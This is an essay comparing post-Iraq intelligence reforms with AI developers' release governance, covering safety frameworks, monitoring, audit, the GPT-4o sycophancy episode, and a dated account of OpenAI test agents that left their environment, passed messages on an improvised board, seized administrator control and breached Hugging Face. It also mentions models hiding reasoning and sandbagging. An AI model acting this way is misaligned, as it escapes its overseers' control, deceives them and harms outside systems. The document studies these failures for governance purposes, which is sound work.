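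## What intelligence services changed after Iraq, and whether it worked

The inquiries found many faults, and over the next few years the American and British governments tried to correct them. The United States relied mainly on law and written rules, while Britain relied more on training and on encouraging officials to speak up. The U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* responded to the attacks of September 2001 as much as to Iraq, and it passed before the Silberman-Robb commission had reported. It created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to oversee all the agencies, so the head of the CIA no longer spoke for the others. The DNI's office, the ODNI, later issued Directive 203, which sets the standards for American analysts' work.

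### Making analysts consider the alternative

Before the war, nobody in the US or British government had written down the case that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies analysed alternatives. The Silberman-Robb commission advised against leaving the whole task to one office, because it feared that a permanent office of dissenters would lose credibility, fail to attract good analysts and develop biases of its own. It wanted the DNI to assign devil's advocates and red teams case by case, and to train every analyst to question assumptions.

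The commission also defended the overlap between agencies. Most of the 15 intelligence organisations had their own analysts, and the commission thought this let them compete and reach different answers. The record on Iraq supports this only in part, because agencies that share an assumption will compete only over the details. The Energy Department's specialists were right about the aluminium tubes, and Australia's defence analysts were more cautious than their civilian colleagues, but neither group asked whether Iraq had any weapons at all.

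The DNI's office first issued Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. Under the 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternatives, particularly when their judgments are very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have large effects. They should also list the indicators that would make each alternative more or less likely. In October 2002, analysts following this standard would have written down what inspectors could expect to find if Iraq was telling the truth, and could then have compared that with the inspectors' reports that winter. But a drafter could still meet the standard with one paragraph that raises the alternative and dismisses it.

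The commission thought the most damaging weakness was that analysts failed to admit when they had too little information to make a defensible judgement. Directive 203 does less to address this than to promote the analysis of alternatives. It requires analysts to explain gaps in their knowledge, but it also encourages them to make hard judgements even at the risk of being wrong. That encouragement is sensible for timid analysts, but the analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate were not timid.

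### Making doubt visible

Some of the estimate's faults were faults of wording, and Directive 203 deals with these in most detail. An analyst who states a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
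| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts report confidence separately from likelihood, because confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. They must not put both in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them.

The directive also covers layering. Analysts should now state any assumption on which an argument depends and explain what follows if it is wrong. Had this rule applied in 2002, readers of that year's estimate would have learned how much the judgment about Iraq's chemical stockpile depended on an assumption about a tanker truck.

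Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias. The directive "strongly encourages", but does not require, a summary of which sources matter most to the main judgements. Readers of such a summary would have known that the biological case rested largely on Curveball. However, analysts can include only what the collectors have told them. The Silberman-Robb commission had wanted analysts to go further and provide citations for every judgement, with links to the raw reports where security allowed.

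The directive is weaker on disputes between agencies. Under it, analysts should consider significant differences fully and bring them to readers' attention. The 2002 estimate already did that for the tubes, but it did not include a reply from the majority to the dissent, and the directive does not explicitly require one.

Thomas Fingar, who came from the State Department bureau that had dissented in 2002, was the DNI's first deputy for analysis. In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) describes most of the required standards as a repackaging of what good analysts already did. He considered getting the agencies to work together just as important. His office set out to turn the president's daily brief from a CIA product into a joint one. It also built a shared online workspace for drafts and a library where analysts could find out that a report existed even if they were not cleared to read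 it. Before the war, analysts at other agencies could not see most of the CIA's papers on the tubes.

Fingar believes that the reforms made analysis better and more useful, and he recalls President Bush telling him that he had restored Bush's confidence in it. But Fingar is judging his own work, and a president's confidence in analysis doesn't show that it is accurate.

An estimate on Iran from November 2007, when Fingar chaired the National Intelligence Council, offers better evidence. The agencies reversed an earlier judgement and concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The administration was pressing for tougher action against Iran and did not welcome this conclusion, but the government published the key judgements. The drafters explained their terms for probability and set the new conclusions beside those of 2005. However, they left it to a footnote to explain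 that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared work on enriching uranium, which was an important qualification. Critics complained that the headline finding misled people who did not read the footnote.

### Someone to complain to

The act also tried to protect analysts from pressure. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity* requires the DNI to ensure that finished intelligence is reviewed by someone who had no part in producing it. A companion provision gave analysts an ombudsman who could advise them, arbitrate disputes and look into complaints of bias or politicisation.

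Under Directive 203, the ombudsman holds no other post in the DNI's office and keeps complaints confidential, except in cases of serious misconduct or breaches of the law. Analysts at other agencies must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they think those would expose them. The ombudsman can make recommendations, but the directive gives the ombudsman no power to change a paper or stop a dismissal.

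In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Barry Zulauf says he always wears the standards on a card around his neck, and asks whether everyone pays attention to them. As ombudsman, Zulauf investigated the agencies' work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He told the Senate in January 2021 that political concerns had delayed, distorted or obstructed some of the analysis. He also found that some analysts working on China had been reluctant to put their work forward because they disliked the policies it might support. An ombudsman can therefore detect bias among analysts as well as pressure from above, although Zulauf's report came two months after the election.

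Congress has since required annual training and, in a law passed in December 2025, an annual survey of staff about the objectivity of analysis (U.S. Congress, 2025). ODNI had asked analysts about distortion and suppression of their work in earlier surveys. The new survey gives legislators another source of information, but the same law ended the DNI's annual briefing to Congress on the reviews of finished intelligence.

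### Britain's culture of challenge

After Butler's review, Britain created a professional head of intelligence analysis, who sets standards and oversees training across government. British analysts now use a "probability yardstick" much like the American table. On the British yardstick, "likely" means 55 to 75%. After Chilcot's report, the Ministry of Defence issued guidance on "reasonable challenge", meant to help staff question a plan and to help their superiors respond well when they do.

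In *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017), Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee considered whether this was enough. It welcomed the government's support for a culture of challenge but found little to enforce it. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, told the committee that the spirit of challenge within meetings mattered more than which meetings took place. When members asked what he could do if a prime minister bypassed the Cabinet, he said he could go on giving advice and, if the job became impossible, resign. He added that there was no such problem at the time.

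The committee was not reassured, since the next prime minister might behave differently. It recommended that the cabinet secretary be able to request a written direction when a prime minister ignored the proper procedure for a decision. Britain already used a similar system for public spending. A department's top official who objects to a payment can ask the minister for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official must carry it out, but the minister takes responsibility and Parliament's auditors learn of it.

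Heywood feared this would create tension between the cabinet secretary and the prime minister. Chilcot had "a little sympathy, but not total" with the idea. He was reluctant to copy the spending rules but thought it vital to record any serious disagreement with a major decision, and the reasons for it, even if the record stayed secret for years. Such a record puts less pressure on a minister, who can ignore a note in the archives but has to respond to a request for a direction before the official will act.

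A direction might have made Blair put in writing that he was going to war without a Cabinet committee on Iraq or full written legal advice, but it would not have stopped him. Chilcot also described ministers as "passive" about the legal advice, and a rule for officials would not have made ministers ask more questions.

The committee also wanted the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) not to be seeking promotion. It noted that Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC when it produced the September dossier, went on to head the Secret Intelligence Service with Blair's approval. Butler's committee had similarly recommended in 2004 that the chairman be someone who was probably in his last post. The parliamentary committee had to repeat the point 13 years later, which suggests that government finds it easier to issue guidance than to change who controls officials' careers. The parliamentary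 committee had limited evidence on the culture of challenge. It heard one witness, Heywood, and otherwise relied on Chilcot's report and Chilcot's testimony to another committee.

### What the experiments found

Governments adopted most of these reforms because they seemed sensible, and researchers have tested only a few of them. The results are discouraging for two of the best-known methods, assigned devil's advocates and structured analytic techniques.

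*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better ideas than the devil's advocate did, whatever the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held. One likely reason is that people do not have to change the mind of someone who is only playing a role, so they can treat the objections as a formality.

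The researchers studied laboratory groups and measured the ideas people produced, not whether their forecasts came true. An agency also cannot always find a sincere dissenter. In 2002 it might have found one on the aluminum tubes, but hardly anyone inside government believed that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. On a question like that, the only option is to assign someone to dissent. The experiments suggest asking that person to work out the alternative and the evidence that would support it, because simply arguing the other side may only harden opinions.

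Structured techniques are step-by-step methods for reducing bias. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, developed the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help choose between them, so the analyst concentrates on evidence that is inconsistent with at least one. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the strongest.

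ACH might have shown analysts how little of their evidence ruled out a disarmed Iraq. But marking each item "consistent" or "inconsistent" leaves out how strongly it favors one hypothesis over another. In the earlier example, inspectors could have found nothing whether or not Iraq had the weapons. An analyst using ACH might therefore set the inspection aside, although it should have lowered a 90% belief in the weapons to about 82%.

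*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 intelligence analysts were randomly assigned to use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) or not. All worked on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and the technique may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

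Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on an intelligence scenario in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias*. She found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the tendency to weigh evidence according to the order in which it arrives.

Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of RAND, an American research institute, were more positive in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016). In a small pilot review of intelligence papers, they found that those that used the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. That is useful, since the worst omission on Iraq was a possibility nobody had covered. But the techniques may not have caused the difference, because more careful analysts may be more likely to use them. Covering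 more possibilities also does not mean judging them correctly. The researchers reported that the agencies themselves did not systematically check whether the techniques worked.

It is also difficult to judge whether a paper meets Directive 203. In *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people rate 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems against criteria drawn from the directive. Individual ratings were unreliable, even though the raters had received training and practised together. Averages across several raters were reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters for each paper.

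Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, on a scale where 1 means no random error. If the raters' errors are independent, the standard formula for the reliability of three averaged ratings gives:

(3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The 0.4 is only an illustration. Even perfectly reliable ratings would show only that people agree on whether a paper meets the standards, not that its conclusions are right. Outsiders have also found it hard to examine the ODNI's own rating scale, because the document describing it did not appear to be public, as Van Gelder (2019) noted in *the odni rating scale issues abound*.

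The experiments therefore support using several raters and, where possible, preferring a sincere dissenter to an assigned one. They give little reason to rely on ACH to cure bias. The case for source statements, explicit assumptions, ombudsmen and separate agencies rests on the Iraq record and common sense. These reforms address faults the inquiries documented in detail, but there seems to be no good comparison of how agencies perform with and without them. Source statements probably need such a test least, because they take little effort to write and readers of the 2002 estimate plainly lacked the information they provide.

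### The dismissals of 2025

All these reforms were meant to improve what analysts write and what their readers learn from it. In 2025 the United States faced a different problem when its leaders removed officials whose organisations had produced unwelcome assessments.

That March, President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He said Venezuela's government was directing the gang. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council concluded that the government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The council also recorded that FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

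Emails reported by The New York Times show that in the weeks before the council finished this assessment, Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, wanted analysts to rethink an earlier version. That was acceptable by the Silberman-Robb commission's standard. But Kent also asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", which is a reason to change the text regardless of the evidence. The analysts kept their main conclusion.

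The assessment became public in early May, and about a week later Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on pleasing the president.

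In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials said Kruse was removed because of a loss of confidence in him. In June, the agency had assessed in a preliminary, low-confidence report that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes obliterated the programme.

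The public evidence does not prove that either assessment caused the dismissals. Leaders are entitled to choose their senior officials, and the complaints against Collins may have had some basis. But analysts know who lost their jobs and what those people's organisations had written shortly before, and this can influence how they word their next paper even without proof. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence officers are learning from a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances that they must stay silent to keep their jobs. If she is right, the effect will be hard to detect because it would consist of papers that officers chose not to write.

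In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Asia Times, Gabbard told Congress the following month that it was up to the president to judge whether Iran had posed an imminent threat. Kent, by then director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned over the war and said in his resignation letter that Trump had ignored briefings that the threat was not imminent. Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat, wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that senior decision-makers had apparently discounted American assessments that were less optimistic than Israel's. If so, analysts were still producing unwelcome estimates months after the dismissals, and leaders were setting them aside.

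That June the acting DNI, Bill Pulte, began removing staff from the office that Congress had created in 2004. Early reports differed on how many people were affected. *Trump administration conducting mass firings at top US intelligence agency* (Express Tribune, 2026) relayed a CNN report that hundreds faced dismissal, while the blog post *Acting DNI Pulte Removes 51 from Agency* (Sundance, 2026) quoted CBS's count of six people fired and 45 sent back to their home agencies. One of CBS's sources called the cuts thoughtful and methodical. The administration says it is acting against a "deep state", while critics told NPR that it is dismantling much of what the government built after 2001 (Myre, 2026, *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*).

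Congress has so far put more effort into the standards than into protecting the people who apply them. On 20 May 2026 the Senate committee approved a bill that would write Directive 203 into law. At the same meeting it voted 9 to 8 against adding whistleblower protections. Senator Ron Wyden said some of these protections had been in the committee's bills for the previous five years. However, the bill would stop intelligence chiefs from obstructing whistleblowers by refusing to tell them how to contact Congress securely.

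Making the directive law would not settle a dispute like the one over Venezuela. The directive forbids analysts to let a policy preference shape their judgements. Gabbard's office accused the council's leaders of political bias, and her critics accused her of punishing the council for its independence. Someone whom neither side can dismiss has to decide which is right. At present, an analyst who thinks the DNI has distorted an assessment can go to the ombudsman, who reports to one of the DNI's deputies.

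## How a risk estimate reaches a release decision at an AI developer

Testers at an AI company who think a model is too dangerous to release are in much the same position as that analyst, because they must make their case to people inside the organisation they are criticising. Their chances of succeeding depend partly on the company's safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for, how it must respond to the results, and who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind have each published one. The frameworks differ in who makes the decision and how much the board learns about it.

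### OpenAI's chain of decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It rates a model High if the model would significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI may not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

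OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, supervises this work. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until their concerns are resolved.

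The committee therefore depends heavily on briefings from the executives whose decision it may have to reverse. OpenAI also promised it regular technical reports and contact with the safety and security teams. The contact gives a worried tester another way to reach a director, unless executives choose who attends the meetings.

It is less clear who runs the tests. In an early version of the framework, OpenAI gave the technical work to a single Preparedness team, which reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded this team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI denied the report but confirmed that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all under its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

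Specialists may well do better tests in their own fields, but dividing the tests by subject could also divide knowledge. This happened at the CIA, where some officials knew that Curveball was a doubtful source and others knew how much depended on him. OpenAI points out in the framework that a model skilled enough at hacking and able to act on its own for long periods could disable the safeguards the company uses to track every other risk. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group therefore have to make sure that the people testing for biological risks know what the cyber testers have found.

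A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI must record the results of its risk assessment in a model report. It must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the European Union. That board and the Safety and Security Committee receive any material changes to the framework, which OpenAI must reassess at least once a year.

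### What OpenAI tightened in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and there were signs that Astra, a model in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI described its immediate measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also paused its largest planned training run and began requiring stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Automated monitors now check the most capable models whenever those models use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary,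 they page the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The majority behind the American estimate on Iraq had no such burden and could leave the State Department's objections unanswered. But the rule applies only to alarms from the monitoring system, and OpenAI announced no similar deadline for answering a tester who objects to a release.

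OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. It let some training and testing of the model continue under its strictest security rules and kept many other activities paused. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. It had never before rated a model Critical. Whether OpenAI followed the framework in August depends on whether its new security rules already met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judged.

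OpenAI went further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called its guidelines initial and was still working on a framework to codify them. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

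Requiring a case during training matters because an estimate made halfway through reaches executives before they have promised customers a product, when it is easier for them to act on it. By March 2003, in contrast, British and American leaders were too committed to the invasion to welcome a new estimate of Iraq's weapons.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in May 2025, staff wrote a capability report when a model might need stronger safeguards. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had to ask other staff for comments on the report, and they decided whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to send the board their decision, the report and the comments. The same papers went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose a majority of its directors. The trust's members have no financial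 stake in the company. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around periodic risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models as a group.

Google DeepMind relied more on committees in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. Staff ran early-warning tests to check whether a model was nearing a dangerous level of ability. If it was, they drew up a response plan for approval by a corporate body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Once a model had reached that level, the company could make it generally available only after such a body had accepted a safety case. The company revised the framework in September 2025.

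The table sets OpenAI's arrangements beside what the other two companies had committed to in those 2025 versions.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Specialist teams under the head of safety | Company staff | Company staff |
| What they produce | Findings for the Safety Advisory Group; a model report | A capability report | A response plan; a safety case for the most dangerous models |
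| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, who comment on the report | Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same corporate bodies |
| Who can overrule | The board | Nobody named; the board approves changes to the policy | Nobody named |
| What the board sees | Briefings on major releases and regular technical reports | The decision, the report and staff comments | Not specified |

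Under these rules, Anthropic's directors were entitled to the most information. A director who reads the testers' report and the objections from the testers' colleagues can notice a caveat that an executive would have left out of a briefing. However, the directors received these documents only after the chief executive had made the release decision.

### Where an estimate could be lost

The people gathering evidence on Iraq asked how many weapons it was making without asking whether it had any. A developer can make the same mistake by testing only for dangers it has already listed. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria: the route to harm must be plausible; the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability; the danger must be new compared with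 what people could do with 2021 tools; and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure can at most become a research category, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews periodically.

This is reasonable, since a threshold is useless without a way to measure it, but the list protects mainly against dangers that someone has already imagined. OpenAI has some protection against underrating those dangers. It treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is sensible as long as OpenAI makes clear in its reports that it is a precaution and not a finding. Australia's Office of National Assessments stopped making that distinction when it went from suspecting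 that Saddam had weapons to writing that he "must" have them.

Caveats are most likely to disappear between the testers and the board, because the findings become a recommendation, then a decision and finally a briefing. OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a tester can at least check what happened to a warning. Anthropic's 2025 rule was stronger because staff comments went to the board automatically. Google DeepMind did not describe any way for a dissenting tester's view to reach the decision-makers.

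For an AI developer, the equivalent of an unreliable source is usually an unreliable test. A model might do worse on a safety test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging when the model underperforms strategically. OpenAI commits either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities. For models subject to the EU's AI Act only, it must also reassess the risks and update the model report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds. A similar rule would have required Britain's Secret Intelligence Service to tell ministers about its withdrawn reports. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, but it will skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though people might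 still be using the older model after that.

Finally, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If they do, they must have a written justification for accepting the risk, which is more than anyone required of Blair over the planning for post-war Iraq. Stating the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification is especially useful, because staff then know in advance what should make the company reconsider. But OpenAI does not commit to recording in that document where its leaders departed from the group's advice, or to answering the objections.

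The leaders can also relax the standard for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 framework, it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rationale is that holding back achieves little once the danger is available elsewhere. But every company can use the same argument, so the least careful one ends up setting the standard for the rest.

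### Internal audit

A safety team estimates how dangerous a model is. Internal auditors check whether the company's process for making and using such estimates works. They might find out whether the team tested the version the company released, whether a tester's objection reached the Safety Advisory Group, and whether the person who overruled it had the authority to do so. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have internal auditors.

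Internal auditors report to the board because they may have to criticise the chief executive. A safety team that reports through executives lacks this protection if its findings threaten a launch. The American intelligence ombudsman also lacks it.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) worked out what this could look like in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors could work at three levels, which the researchers compared as follows:

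| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and safeguards work | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, how concerns move up, who can override | Slowly | Low | Low |

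The ratings are the researchers' judgement. If they are accurate, the cheapest kind of audit is also the most relevant to the failures over Iraq, many of which depended on who saw a document and who had to respond to it.

The researchers discuss three other choices. The first is who does the audits. A company could hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm, or put outside specialists under an audit chief on its staff. Using its own auditors makes leaks less likely, but outsiders can more easily be independent. The second is how to give auditors the sensitive material they need. The company could limit the risk by granting access in stages, for a limited time or in a secure room. The third is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would happen about once every three releases, so the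 researchers also consider quarterly, rapid and continuous audits.

Even a good audit would have missed the largest error over Iraq, because an auditor checking procedure would have had no reason to ask whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Few developers had committed to anything of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail.

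The researchers also found that most companies had almost nothing on how they would discover risks they had not already thought of. Many reserved the right to act "as appropriate" even on serious matters such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

These scores measure what companies had written down, so a company with good habits and a vague document would score badly. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had earlier proposed the risk management framework they used to score the companies, and a different framework would give different totals. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. The low governance scores therefore can't be explained by criteria that no AI company could meet.

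### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has publicly described how it decided to release a model update despite doubts about it. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and on 2 May published an account of the decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

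Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests. In an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old, those with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable results. It relied on the results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

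Users' approval was weak evidence because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI should have expected good A/B test results whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering. Users' approval probably also contributed to the fault itself, since the company had added a training reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Only the testers had evidence that could distinguish the two explanations, but it was a vague impression that had to be weighed against numerical results.

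So the warning arrived, but it was incomplete. An executive would have found it hard to delay a launch just because a few testers found the tone odd. Somebody needed to ask them what specifically had bothered them and then design a test for it, much as the CIA needed to compare Iraq's tubes with the specifications of the Italian rocket.

OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to people's hands-on impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes to its models. The promise to act on qualitative evidence addresses the fault most directly, but the people who have to keep it are the ones who preferred the figures the first time.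 The account is OpenAI's own, so it is hard to know how strongly the testers expressed their concerns.

### Staff doubts in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

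The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show what most employees at two large companies think. It is also unclear how many of them had put their concerns into a formal risk assessment. If they had not, a journalist may have heard the concerns before a director did.

The companies' leaders had heard the general warning, and some were repeating it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research had written that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". But a leader can agree with a warning and still fail to act on it, as Blair did over post-war Iraq, so what the companies did about this warning is better evidence than what their leaders said.

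An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to make time for more security. If these descriptions are accurate, both companies had changed their plans, which is some evidence that they were responding to the risk. Neither company said in its reply whether the models its staff were worried about could be released safely.

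One option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model internal could also exempt it from part of the review process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* goes further and requires safeguards for a Critical model during development and for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyberattacks. But a company that decides against a release has no launch date by which someone must write the justification and brief the board.

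## The warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since late May, and two employees had told executives months before the breach that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. These earlier warnings can be compared with what followed, whereas nobody can yet say whether the staff who spoke to Axios in November were right.

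On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report on the breach and a shorter post for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### From the first sighting to the breach

The models were working as agents, which means that each copy carried out a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI intended many of them to work alone and without the internet. In May some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, which became an improvised message board. The technical report by OpenAI gives these dates for what staff learned and did:

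| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
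| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the software store | Rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to unusual activity in the store | Began stopping the tests |
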